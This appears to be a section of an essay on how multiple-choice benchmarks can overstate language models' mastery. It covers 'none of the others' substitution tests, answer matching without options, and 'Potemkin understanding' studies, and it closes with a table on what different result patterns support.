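Mastery of the material should let a solver detect when no option is right. The usual test for this replaces the right answer with "none of the others" or a similar phrase, which then becomes the right choice. Matching the question to a familiar answer no longer works, because that answer is missing.

A solver like AristoRoBERTa scores each option without seeing the others, so it cannot meaningfully score "none of the others". An equivalent test would set a minimum score and let the solver give no answer when no option reaches it.

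Replacing the right option can greatly lower the scores of models that read all the options together. When Song and Park replaced it with "No Answer" in 1,000 ARC questions, the average score of three small models fell from 91.4% to 40.8%. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work through the options in writing.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, used 13,346 questions from MMLU to run the test on larger models. They first filtered out questions for which the replacement might not make sense.

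| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

A model's original score is a poor predictor of how far the score will drop when wrong answers are added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started 14 points above DeepSeek-R1-70B and ended 20 points below it. On average, the models tested lost 57% of their original score.

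GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below chance, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain it. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is usually wrong in exams. A drop in score therefore reflects both a failure to reject wrong answers and a tendency to avoid this phrase. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tested a similar phrase as both a right and a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when the phrase was the right answer.

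Memorised questions may also contribute. On university entrance questions that had never been public, o3-mini's score fell from 92% to 77%, a relative drop of 16%, compared with 27% on MMLU. Sánchez Salido and colleagues see such differences as a sign that models remember public questions, but the two sets of questions also differ in subject and difficulty.

Eltahir and colleagues gave models sets of five questions about a long article, with one shared list of options for each set. They removed two of the right answers from each list and told the models that they could answer "none", so the suspicious phrase "none of these" did not appear among the options. For comparison, they also asked the questions separately, with that phrase printed as an option.

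| Model | Accuracy on questions with a right answer in the shared list | Impossible questions answered anyway, shared list | Impossible questions answered anyway, "none of these" printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.8% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 27.8% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% | 99.3% | 52.2% |

The three Gemini models were almost equally accurate when a right answer was available but differed greatly when none was, partly because some were more willing to decline. Gemini 3.8 Flash also declined 20.3% of the questions that had a right answer, compared with 4.6% for Flash-Lite. Printing "none of these" as an option reduced false answers for every model, but it made ten of the eleven models decline more questions they could have answered.

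Gemini 3.8 Flash is another example of a model that can be poor at rejecting impossible questions even though its score drops little. On the same collection of articles, it lost only about 3 points when the lists grew from four options to 20, but it answered one in six impossible questions. On GPQA, it answered 38% of them. More written reasoning might have helped the models recognize that these questions were impossible.

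In another version of the test, from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), models rewrote a question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered the new question in a separate request. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. With standard errors of 0.15 to 0.21, only Gemini was clearly above chance. A model may fail because its rewrite left a right answer among the other options, rather than because it answered badly.

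### Asking without options

Removing the answer options takes away both the clues in them and the chance to eliminate wrong ones. Answers are then harder to mark, because a right answer can be worded in many ways. Chandak and colleagues mark them with a procedure called answer matching.

1. Give the model only the question and have it write an answer.
2. Give a second model the question, the written answer and the official answer.
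3. Have the second model decide whether the two answers mean the same.

They checked this procedure on hard mathematics problems, where an ordinary program can mark free answers reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program's marks and 0 is chance, answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small marking model of 1.7 billion parameters. Multiple-choice marks for the same problems scored only 0.26. In 85% of the cases where they disagreed with the program, the model being tested had picked the right option but could not produce a right answer on its own.

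*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 questions about the news, both with five answer options and with none. All six did worse without options. The gap was about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. If these figures are percentage points, lucky guessing can't explain all of GPT-4o-mini's gap, because blind guessing among five options adds at most 20 points, and less for a model that knows some of the answers. In that case, GPT-4o-mini must also have gained from recognising answers or ruling some out.

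A two-step test can measure how much the answer options help a model, without grading free-text answers. The model first reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and must choose immediately. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares this with letting the model see the options while it reasons. Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason in writing, gained more from seeing the options from the start than any of the non-reasoning models did.

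Without answer options, comparison questions, such as Borchmann's example about the animal with the greatest mass, make no sense. Other questions have more right answers than the official one. Someone asked how to separate iron filings from pepper could sensibly suggest blowing the pepper away, but a marker that looks only for "magnet" would reject this. People should therefore remove or rewrite unsuitable questions before comparing the scores.

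Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber also suggest keeping the options and asking for an explanation. In their example, a model has to say what heat, light and sound are forms of. It picks "fuel" but explains that all three are forms of energy. The explanation shows that the model has relevant knowledge despite its wrong choice, and a poor explanation could equally show that a correct choice was lucky. But marking explanations reliably is harder than comparing short answers.

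### Defining a concept and using it

A model that answers well without being shown options may still fall short of mastery. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes models that explain a concept correctly but can't use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. An exam can cover only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but examiners can choose ones that nobody with a common misunderstanding would get entirely right. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong.

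Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. After a correct definition, the models had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. They failed about 28% of the classification questions and 40% of each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised the mistake.

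A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions without understanding them, and that no group of people took the same tasks. The second objection is stronger, because Mancoridis and colleagues offer only examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and these don't replace human scores. They address the first objection by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions, but this requirement only modestly improved the models' results on further questions.

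The reply's writer also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues double their failure rates. They do this only for classification, where they rescale the rate so that 1 is what guessing would produce. Their reported 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of answers were wrong. The writer also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not rescale, so the reply's 20% for those tasks should be 40%. The writer still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

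Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2%. But consistency alone isn't a sign of mastery. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's later study of ten models, the more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors identified.

The gap between knowing something and using it also depends on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can recognise what a character in a story believes and then apply that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another set, the models' gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. Presenting the task differently closed part of the gap, so a failure to apply knowledge doesn't always mean the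 knowledge is absent.

Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to interpret both successes and failures cautiously. People who can explain something can usually also predict it or diagnose faults in it, so one skill is good evidence of the others. In language models, different mechanisms may produce each skill, so a correct choice among eight options is weaker evidence that a model can explain or use the answer than it would be for a pupil.

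Aristo's test avoids one weakness of ordinary exams by drawing its distractors from the solver's own mistakes instead of the mistakes examiners expect from people. It can therefore find errors such as answering "gradient" for the condition of the air. But it tests only whether the solver chooses correctly, so the other abilities need separate tests.

### What each pattern of results supports

The table assumes that any drop is too large or too small for sampling error to explain.

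| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small drop, with no other tests | The solver can handle these particular added options | Whether cues, weak or outdated distractors, or a low starting score explain it |
| Small drop from a high score, with freshly chosen and checked distractors | The solver can reject nearly all the wrong answers in the pool | Whether it can reject wrong answers from elsewhere, or produce and use the right one |
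| Small drop and a high answer-only score | The solver may not need the question | Whether it uses shallow patterns or works out the missing question |
| Large drop with unchecked distractors | The added options affect the solver's choices | How many of its "wrong" choices are correct |
| Large drop with checked distractors, beyond the loss of lucky guesses | Many earlier right answers depended on the examiners' choice of wrong ones | Whether the solver lacks the knowledge or fails to use it |
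| Small drop, but many answers when no option is right | The solver ranks options well but is poor at rejecting them all | Whether it would do better with a clearer way to decline |
| Small drop, but a much lower score without options | The solver recognises answers that it can't produce | Whether the open questions were specific enough and the marking fair |
| Correct definitions, but frequent failures to apply them | The solver's knowledge doesn't reliably carry over to use | Whether people who give the same definitions would do better |
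| Small drop with strong, checked distractors, and good results on all the other tests | Mastery is the best explanation for the material tested | Whether the solver knows the easy things that no one thought to ask |
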